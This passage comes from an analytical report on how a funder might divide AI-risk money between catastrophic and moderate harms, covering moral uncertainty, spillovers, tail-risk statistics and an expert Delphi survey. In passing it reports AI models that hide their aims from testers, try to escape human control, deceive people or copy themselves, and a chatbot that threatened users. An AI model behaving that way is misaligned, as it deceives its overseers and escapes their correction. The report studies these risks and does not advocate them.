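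They also applied the rule to rough estimates for seven real dangers. The answer depended on η, which measures how much more a loss hurts when people are poorer and was 2 in the example above. When η is 2, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. When η is 4, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Raising η makes rare, severe events matter more, and in their estimates a climate catastrophe happens a tenth as often as bioterrorism but does almost seven times as much damage.

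The ordinary rule still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them, or when η is 1. The invented funder's $100 million is about three millionths of American GDP, so the funder can assess each grant separately. Even a million deaths are a small loss by this standard. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given fraction of the population as at least five times as bad as losing the same fraction of consumption, which makes a million deaths worldwide equivalent to losing about 0.06% of consumption. Their result matters much more for proposals such as Jones's, which would spend 15.8% of GDP on AI risk alone. A society that spent that much should require a larger benefit from pandemic defences before paying for them.

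In this model, other dangers make it more valuable to prevent a catastrophe as long as η is above 1, because preventing a loss of income is worth more to people whom other disasters have already made poor. Thorstad's background risk makes prevention less valuable because the loss in question is extinction, and preventing extinction this century is worth less if humanity will probably die out in the next one.

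### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview a funder finds highly plausible. In his clearest example, the best global health charity in 2016 could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against caging hens could provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, and no good if hens don't matter morally.

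If a funder averages over the two views, the result depends on the unit. Open Philanthropy explained the problem in a January 2018 update. Suppose a funder has a 10% credence that a chicken counts 1% as much as a person, and 90% that it counts for nothing. Measured in human welfare, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a person on average, which is enough to send much of the money to chickens. Measured in chicken welfare, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to people. Open Philanthropy found no clear principle for choosing between the units, and saw the same difficulty in comparing a "long-termist" worldview with a "near-termist" one.

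The update proposes dividing the money into separate budgets, each of which follows one worldview. Equal budgets are the simplest version, though the update calls them "blunt and unprincipled". It would give more to a worldview that seems more plausible, has more at stake, has unusually good opportunities or gets little from other philanthropists. It tentatively assigns at least half of all capital to long-termist work and roughly 10% to "straightforward charity", meaning GiveWell's recommendations.

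Karnofsky also defends diversification as a fair agreement. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich. They might agree that whoever does should fund everyone's favourite cause until returns diminish sharply. On his estimate of returns, the rich person would then do half as much good by their own values, but the others would gain far more than the rich person lost. This argument goes beyond maximising expected value, because it gives each set of values a claim on the money even if the funder thinks another set has more at stake.

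### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Fixed budgets waste opportunities to trade. Bostrom (2009) suggested thinking of moral uncertainty as a parliament, which he called "a kind of metaphor". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the decision maker's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know this.

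In one example, Kira is choosing dinner. The moral view she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie. Her other views all condemn the pork pie, and one also condemns the linguine with clams. None of the delegates representing these views in her moral parliament strongly objects to lentil curry, so the parliament probably chooses it, although many delegates would have preferred something else.

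The parliament resists fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous. But its preferences can be cyclic. With three equally credible theories, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Settling many decisions in a single vote would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord also admit that specifying the rules fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

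### Portfolio solutions of the invented problem

Suppose the invented funder is equally drawn to two worldviews, one in which only catastrophes matter and one in which only moderate harms do, and allots $50 million to each. In expectation, this equal split does less than $1 million a year worse than the best split. In the 1% scenario, however, it falls $257 million short of the best result, compared with $161 million for the two-thirds split. The funder gives that scenario a 5% probability, so the additional $96 million shortfall lowers the expected result by only about $5 million. The equal split makes up most of that by preventing more moderate harm if catastrophe is very unlikely.

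Supporters of both worldviews can do better by making a deal, and Open Philanthropy's update proposes one. Suppose they expect to learn the true probability before spending the $100 million. They agree that all of it will go to the catastrophe worldview if the probability is 1%, all to the moderate-harm worldview if it is 0.001%, and half to each otherwise.

| | Fixed shares | Deal |
|---|---|---|
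| Expected catastrophe loss prevented per year | $40.7 million | $54.9 million |
| Expected moderate loss prevented per year | $30.8 million | $41.3 million |

Each side gains about a third, because it gets more money when that money does the most good by its own standard. In practice, nobody is about to learn the true probability, so people with different worldviews would have to make deals that depend on weaker evidence, and they would gain less.

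An equal split also requires supporters of the second worldview to distrust the funder's probabilities or give present victims a special claim. If they accept the probabilities and merely set future generations aside, they will want to spend about $17 million of their $50 million on catastrophes, which brings the total for catastrophes back to $67 million.

### Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell

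Open Philanthropy, under its new name of Coefficient Giving, still defends worldview diversification. In November 2026 it and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the total for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion:

- $1 billion in 2026
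- $1.5 billion in 2027 for GiveWell's core grantmaking
- $2 billion across 2027 and 2028 for malaria

Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It funds AI safety work, including work by Redwood Research, which it helped start, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

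Reid justifies the increase mostly by expected value within global health. More donors will probably arrive soon, so saving a life costs less now than it will later, and charities need time to expand before they can use larger sums. Reid acknowledges that the extra money makes the marginal grant less cost-effective. Worldview diversification explains why a funder this worried about AI has a separate global health budget at all.

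The global health money buys things like mosquito nets rather than protection from voice-cloning fraud. It includes $62.6 million for a campaign in Nigeria that will distribute more than 16 million nets. A funder that decides to spend half its money on people alive today still has to find what helps them most, which is unlikely to be research on chatbots or scams. Moral uncertainty is therefore a much better reason to divide a whole philanthropic budget than an AI safety budget. It applies to the hypothetical $100 million only if someone has already reserved that money for AI.

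### Arbitrary shares

Nobody has a good method for setting the shares. The 2018 update supports its 10% for straightforward charity with a feeling that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much. An equal split also depends on how worldviews are counted. The update considers four worldviews, long-termist and near-termist, each with and without animals. It treats the two long-termist ones as almost the same because they recommend similar work. If each worldview got an equal share, merging those two would cut the long-termist share from a half to a third. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this problem because dividing a theory in two doesn't create more delegates, but someone still has to choose the credences.

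For the invented funder, the arbitrariness of the split makes little difference in expectation. Giving catastrophes anything from about a third of the budget to all of it prevents at least 95% as much loss as the best split. A longtermist who thinks the stakes are millions of times larger won't be reassured, and will regard almost every dollar spent on reducing fraud as wasted.

### The whole field's portfolio

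*Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares an investor with many stocks to a whole society of donors rather than to each donor. On this view, a field can be balanced even if each person in it supports only one cause.

The invented problem illustrates this. By the funder's estimates, catastrophes should get about $134 million of the $400 million that other people already spend, but they get only $100 million. The donor with $1 million therefore gives it all to catastrophes, even though they should get only about a third of the field's money overall. Splitting the gift equally for the sake of balance would ignore the existing $400 million, which determines how much the next dollar can do.

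The advice fails if too many donors follow it at once. A hundred people with $1 million each would give $100 million to work on catastrophes, when the best total is $67 million. *Diversity In Giving* discusses several ways to coordinate. Each donor can split their gift between the two causes, but charities then spend more of it on processing donations. Donors can also choose partly at random, in this case giving to work on catastrophes with a probability of two-thirds, or give the money to a larger organisation that divides it for them. If they give one after another and can see earlier gifts, each can support whichever cause is still underfunded.

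## The case that the same work reduces both kinds of harm

Some researchers think it is partly mistaken to treat every dollar the funder spends on moderate harms as a dollar lost to work on catastrophes, as this report has done so far. They argue that both kinds of harm have the same causes, such as unreliable models, weak oversight and companies racing each other. They also argue that moderate harms can build up into a catastrophe, and that concern about one kind of harm doesn't take attention or money from the other. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

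### Shared causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have common root causes. They had helped collect signatures for the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and were answering the complaint that it distracted from present harms. One common cause is that developers can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend. For example, a health system wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending to measure need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them.

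The other root cause Brauner and Chan identify is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. To be more efficient, the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI-generated risk profiles. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to be far more dangerous once AI systems can plan and persuade better than people. Among other measures, they recommend independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also check whether a model tries to escape human control.

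In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one cause of AI harm might lead to another. In their example, a company racing its competitors to develop AI spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. A grant to improve the company's security could prevent the leak, whether that person wanted to run scams or make a weapon.

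These examples are persuasive evidence that both kinds of harm share causes, but the causes are very broad. "Developers can't make systems do what they intend" describes both a health system that used the wrong measure and a future model that hides its aims from its testers, and a remedy for one may be useless for the other.

### Techniques that transfer and techniques that don't

Tools for looking inside models are a good example of work that can help reduce both kinds of harm. One such tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, which forces it to pick out the most informative features. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms such as discrimination, and from AI safety in the narrower sense, which mostly studies the risks of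 capable systems. It found that ethics researchers use autoencoders to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find the concepts a model works with. A better autoencoder could therefore help an auditor check whether a hiring model is tracking applicants' race, or whether a model is deceiving its users.

It is easier to use the same tool for both kinds of harm than to be equally confident in its results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. An auditor of a hiring model can catch a mistake like this by comparing the probe's results with whom the model rejects, but an auditor looking for deception may have nothing to compare them with.

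Correcting the health system's algorithm is work that doesn't transfer. The health system could replace past spending with a direct measure of illness, then check its records to see whether equally sick patients now receive equal care. That could help many people, but researchers wouldn't learn from it how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Much catastrophe research is equally specialised. For example, a method that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen won't protect anyone from a cloned voice.

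Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a learning algorithm both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A funder that assumes all safety work helps with every harm will miss such conflicts.

### Accumulation into catastrophe

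If moderate harms help cause catastrophes, work that reduces those harms could also prevent catastrophes, even if it has no technical connection to them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the harms of existing AI systems may magnify other existential risks. They describe their paper as a first step and ask other researchers to estimate how likely each pathway is.

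The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed the idea furthest in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes a decisive pathway from an accumulative one. On the decisive pathway, a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt existential catastrophe. On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

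Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

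It is easier to believe that such a collapse could happen than that it would be permanent. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly became a global emergency, but the world recovered from it, so it shows only that shocks spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that it takes less to show AI could cause severe disruption than to show it could cause extinction or another permanent loss. However, a catastrophe can kill a million people without being permanent, and a blackout across three continents followed by war could easily kill that many.

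Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, with society sliding towards disaster while nobody meaningfully opposes it. The Character.AI case supports this objection, since two deaths led to lawsuits and then to restrictions on minors. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that they don't reverse the trend. Jedlička still doesn't conclude that the future is safe, because conflict over AI could be very disruptive.

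Slow harms may still get too little attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people find a specific disaster easier to imagine and discuss than damage from millions of daily conversations with AI, in which no single event clearly breaks a rule. This is a good reason to monitor such damage, but it doesn't show that the damage leads to catastrophe.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right, the two pathways need different work. For the decisive pathway, she recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency procedures. For the accumulative pathway, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A grant to monitor the most advanced models would do little to reveal strain in the banking system. She also wants researchers to give the two pathways equal attention, because she sees no inherent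 reason to think the accumulative one less plausible. But the lack of such a reason isn't evidence that they are equally likely, and she gives no probability for either.

Some moderate harms contribute more to catastrophic risk than others, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social harms have no existential implications. In her scenario, the immediate trigger is an attack on power grids, which a funder worried about catastrophes would want to prevent anyway. Disinformation and distrust matter because they make the response fail. The accumulation argument is therefore much stronger for reducing disinformation and distrust than for reducing harms such as faulty consumer advice.

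### Competition for attention and money

Separate projects might still not compete. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) considers media attention, funding and talent. Donors to research on advanced AI were unlikely to fund work that applied only to current systems, so Krakovna compared the two budgets to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The two fields also attracted different people. Krakovna was less positive about media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to write about present problems instead of superintelligence.

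The opposing claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, involves several causal steps. Swoboda and colleagues question each of them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

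In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts individuals from its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes, or their impact.

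As expected, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would support the distraction claim. The P-values are adjusted for multiple tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
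|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative, but it is the largest and just misses the usual threshold for significance, so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Together, the results are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individuals.

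Participants' ratings provide very little evidence about budgets, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly but a funder can't give the same dollar to both. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure grants, staff or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that their finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

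An earlier analysis on the EA Forum, from late 2023, looked at what people did instead of what they thought. Concern about existential risk had risen sharply that spring, yet Google searches for most of the critics and organisations focused on present harms held steady or increased. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most of these searches. The Ford Foundation also kept funding DAIR, Gebru's institute, giving it $1.1 million over two years in August 2023 after $1 million over three years in 2021. There was some evidence that existential risk crowded out present harms, since three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk. None of this is strong evidence, because other events could have driven the searches and foundations can take months to decide on a grant.

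*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Arvind Narayanan as saying that he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks that campaigners on the two sides have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to work together. The same post says, however, that anyone with a limited pool of money has to choose. This applies to the hypothetical funder, which faces a trade-off even if the public doesn't.

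### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 on either subject, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field, compared with roughly half if pairing were random.

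That figure probably covers less than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their own field. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes everyone whose papers mix the two fields, who make up 51% of the authors on the map.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few authors have far more collaborators than everyone else, which would also be true in a united field.

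The papers' content provides better evidence of separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model classify each paper, and checked 272 of its classifications themselves. In 95.4% of the papers, the researchers neither engaged seriously with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. A fifth of those papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with none of the 59 in which the researchers did both.

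This separation supports the claim that the two efforts don't compete, at least for staff, because a grant to one field is unlikely to draw many people away from the other. But it weakens the claim that the same work serves both. If most projects helped with both kinds of harm, more researchers would probably have noticed and worked together. Ideas can still spread between the fields without collaboration, and Roytburg and Miller didn't study citations.

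### Spillovers in the invented problem

Suppose that each dollar the funder spends on moderate harms also does as much against catastrophes as 20 cents of direct spending. If x million dollars go to catastrophes, the other 100 − x million add the equivalent of 0.2 × (100 − x) million. The funder then maximises

100.45 × ln((120 + 0.8x)/100) + 200 × ln((400 − x)/300)

The best x is about 34, so moderate harms now get $66 million instead of $33 million. The table shows how much this split depends on which kind of harm's funding also reduces the other kind.

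| Spillover of one-fifth | Catastrophes | Moderate harms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67 million | $33 million |
| From the funder's moderate-harm spending | $34 million | $66 million |
| From the funder's spending in both directions | $67 million | $33 million |
| From everyone's moderate-harm spending | Nothing | $100 million |

If catastrophe research also helps with moderate harms at the same rate, the two spillovers almost exactly offset each other and the split returns to what it was originally. Overlap alone is therefore not a reason to move money in either direction, because the funder has to know which kind of work helps the other more.

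The last row applies the assumption to other people's spending too. If the funder's work on moderate harms helps prevent catastrophes, so does the $300 million that others already spend on such work. That money then counts as another $60 million of catastrophe work, so catastrophes are less neglected than they appeared, and the funder's next dollar does more good elsewhere.

A fifth may be a generous estimate. If work on moderate harms prevented catastrophes only by keeping those harms from accumulating, accumulated harms would have to cause about 30% of catastrophe risk to produce a spillover that large. The first dollar prevents 67 cents of moderate harm and, since the two expected losses are almost equal, would also prevent about 20 cents of catastrophe loss (30% of 67 cents). Shared techniques could add to the spillover, but only in projects that use them.

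Critics of the overlap argument can accept all of this and still deny that the best project for one goal is the best for the other. If work on moderate harms reduces catastrophic risk one-fifth as much as direct work does, a funder who cares only about catastrophes should still spend nothing on moderate harms. Shared causes would change its decision only if some project aimed at moderate harms did more against catastrophes than the best project aimed at catastrophes. That is possible, but it would be a surprising coincidence, because nobody chose the project for that purpose.

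This reply seems right, and it means that a funder should estimate spillovers project by project. If the funder values both goals, the estimates can affect which work on moderate harms it should support. With a spillover of one-fifth, the first dollar is worth 87 cents instead of 67, so the funder should prefer a project with that spillover to one without it, unless the one without it is at least 30% better at preventing moderate harm. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. That project might well have enough spillover to be preferred, whereas a team that reviews reported scams one by one would have to justify its grant by the fraud it stops.

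## How much of the expected harm comes from catastrophes

In the invented problem, moderate harms and catastrophes are assumed to account for about $10 billion of expected loss a year each. In reality, catastrophes could account for nearly all of the expected harm from AI or almost none of it, depending on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. Researchers can estimate this roughly from records of past losses for small and medium-sized harms, but for catastrophes they have had to ask experts and forecasters what they believe.

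### Power laws

The sizes of earthquakes, wars and power cuts roughly follow a power law. In a power law, events at least k times the minimum size make up

1 ÷ kᵅ of all cases

and, if α is above 1, carry

k ÷ kᵅ of the total loss

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.2, events at least 10,000 times the minimum size are 0.0016% of cases but carry 16% of the loss. If α is 2, they carry only 0.01%.

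If the exponent is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds the same amount of loss. Each step adds less than the one before if the exponent is higher, and more if it is lower. With an exponent below 1, the average loss would be infinite if losses had no upper limit.

Losses from AI have a limit, since a catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive. The table assumes that a single power law describes losses from $40,000, the average for an AI-related scam reported to the FBI, up to the deaths of eight billion people, valued at $10 million each. As in the invented problem, a loss counts as a catastrophe if it is at least $10 trillion.

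| Tail exponent | Cases at least 10,000 times the minimum | Their share of the loss | Share of the loss from catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | Under 0.000001% |
| 1.2 | 0.0016% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 67% | 32% |
| 0.74 | 0.11% | 99% | 90% |

Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 0.74 raises catastrophes' share of expected harm from 2% to 90%. Two funders who disagreed only about the exponent could therefore reasonably choose different priorities, with one spending mostly on moderate harms and the other mostly on catastrophes.

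### AI incident databases

The obvious source for estimating the exponent is the record of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). MIT's tracker rates the severity of the same incidents and now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the yearly number of incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

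These numbers depend on how much publicity incidents receive as well as how much harm occurs. The FBI's count of complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 is about 60 times the number of incidents in the index. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound. Reports are also concentrated in a few kinds of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and that fraud's share grew every year from 2021 to 2025. Counts of deepfakes and scams are a poor basis for estimating how often AI might contribute to a pandemic.

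The severity ratings are even less reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the reviewers had agreed so little. The update also warns that models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which would hide the rare extremes that determine the exponent.

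Giudici and colleagues rank the ten types of harm with an index that measures how unevenly incidents are distributed across the severity levels. Environmental harm comes first because AI incidents hardly ever cause it. It scores 0.461, and the score would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. A separate measure in the paper ranks environmental harm last for severity. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high-ranking types may deserve a closer look when people set priorities, but they also caution that a high score doesn't mean greater severity, and a funder should take that caution seriously.

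### Extrapolating from other disasters

Cyber insurers have better loss data. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, had a language model search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once, and it found more than 150. They used the number of victims to approximate economic loss and fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is only 5.5 times as rare. If AI losses followed the same law, catastrophes would account for most of the expected harm.

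The power-law fit doesn't justify much confidence about larger events. Extrapolated, it predicts a loss of about $200 billion, 100 times the largest in the data, once every 206 years on average. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of their data, the standard deviation of that figure was 621 years. A lognormal distribution, whose tail thins out faster, fitted the data at least as well, but they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

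The extrapolation also doesn't match the historical record. The fitted law implies one event at least ten times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, there were nine between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues point out that most of the losses in that record came before 2005, which is a fair explanation. It also means the distribution changed within a few years, and AI is changing faster than computer security was then.

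Losses from other technologies have similar exponents. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found 0.7 for the number of victims in large losses of identity data. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found about 0.7 for the cost of nuclear accidents between 1957 and 2011, although engineers had predicted a much thinner tail in their safety analyses. The nuclear case is a reason to distrust a technical argument that very large failures are negligible, but it isn't evidence that AI has the same exponent.

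Even if losses followed a power law exactly, the exponent would be hard to estimate. Its standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.12 for an estimate of 1.2 from 100 events. If the true exponent were within one standard error of that estimate, and the limits were the same as in the table, events at least 10,000 times the minimum size could account for anywhere from 5% to 42% of the loss. With an exponent of 1.2, a list of 1,498 incidents, as long as the tracker's in June, would have only about a 2% chance of including an event that large.

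More data would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show that catastrophes belong to the same distribution as the incidents on record. A faulty chatbot and an engineered pandemic harm people in different ways, so the frequency of one needn't predict the frequency of the other. The tail could be thinner than the record implies, because people react to disasters in progress. During the NotPetya cyberattack, companies that hadn't yet been hit switched off their computers. The tail could also be thicker. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models systems that change abruptly when some quantity crosses a critical value, and shows that small random fluctuations near that value can produce a heavy tail. Incidents from before the crossing would give little warning of it.

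Risk modellers therefore fill the gap with judgement. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the known failures of a similar machine without AI, such as a warehouse robot, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability and the shape of the tail, and can revise both as incidents accumulate. This is sensible for a warehouse, but revision may come too late for a catastrophe, and the estimate is then an expert's opinion expressed as a formula.

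### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts on the severity of AI risks in a study published in June 2026. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period up to late 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The table gives the levels for deaths and money.

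| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

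The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The highest figure was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or copying themselves.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
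| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, the risks of environmental harm (12%) and of inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. The panel gave a lot of probability to severity levels between trivial and catastrophic, and most risks had an average severity near "substantial".

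### What the panel's 21.5% means

If a life is valued at $10 million, the catastrophe threshold of a million deaths equals a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An expert who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe could have been thinking of either threshold, or of a global loss of privacy.

The difference reverses the answer to the invented problem. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. If that is the chance of a million deaths, the expected loss is $470 billion a year, and the funder should spend its whole budget on catastrophes. If it is the chance of losing $100 billion, the expected loss is $4.7 billion a year, and with the other figures unchanged, the whole budget should go to moderate harms.

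Some of the panel's catastrophes may also be moderate harms added together, because the experts judged each risk's total harm over five years rather than the harm from a single event. One expert doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which meets the threshold for a catastrophe without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues had set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

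The panel's answers therefore can't be compared directly with the tracker's ratings, which describe single incidents. Both scales come from a harm taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But if a 5 for financial harm meant the same in both, ten AI incidents would each have cost over $100 billion, and losses that large would be widely known. Either the tracker's top rating means less severe harm, or its language model assigned some of those ratings wrongly.

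The 24 risks also overlap, so their percentages shouldn't be added up. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study didn't collect estimates of the chance of at least one catastrophe. Based on its figures, that chance could be anywhere from 21.5%, if the risks all lead to catastrophe in the same possible futures, to more than 85%, if they are independent.

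The fall from 21.5% to 12% is hard to interpret because the mitigation scenario was described so briefly. One expert may have pictured voluntary tests and another a binding treaty. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the answers, and they acknowledge that larger risks had more room to fall. The drop shows that the panel thought feasible measures would help, but it doesn't show how much a given research budget would achieve.

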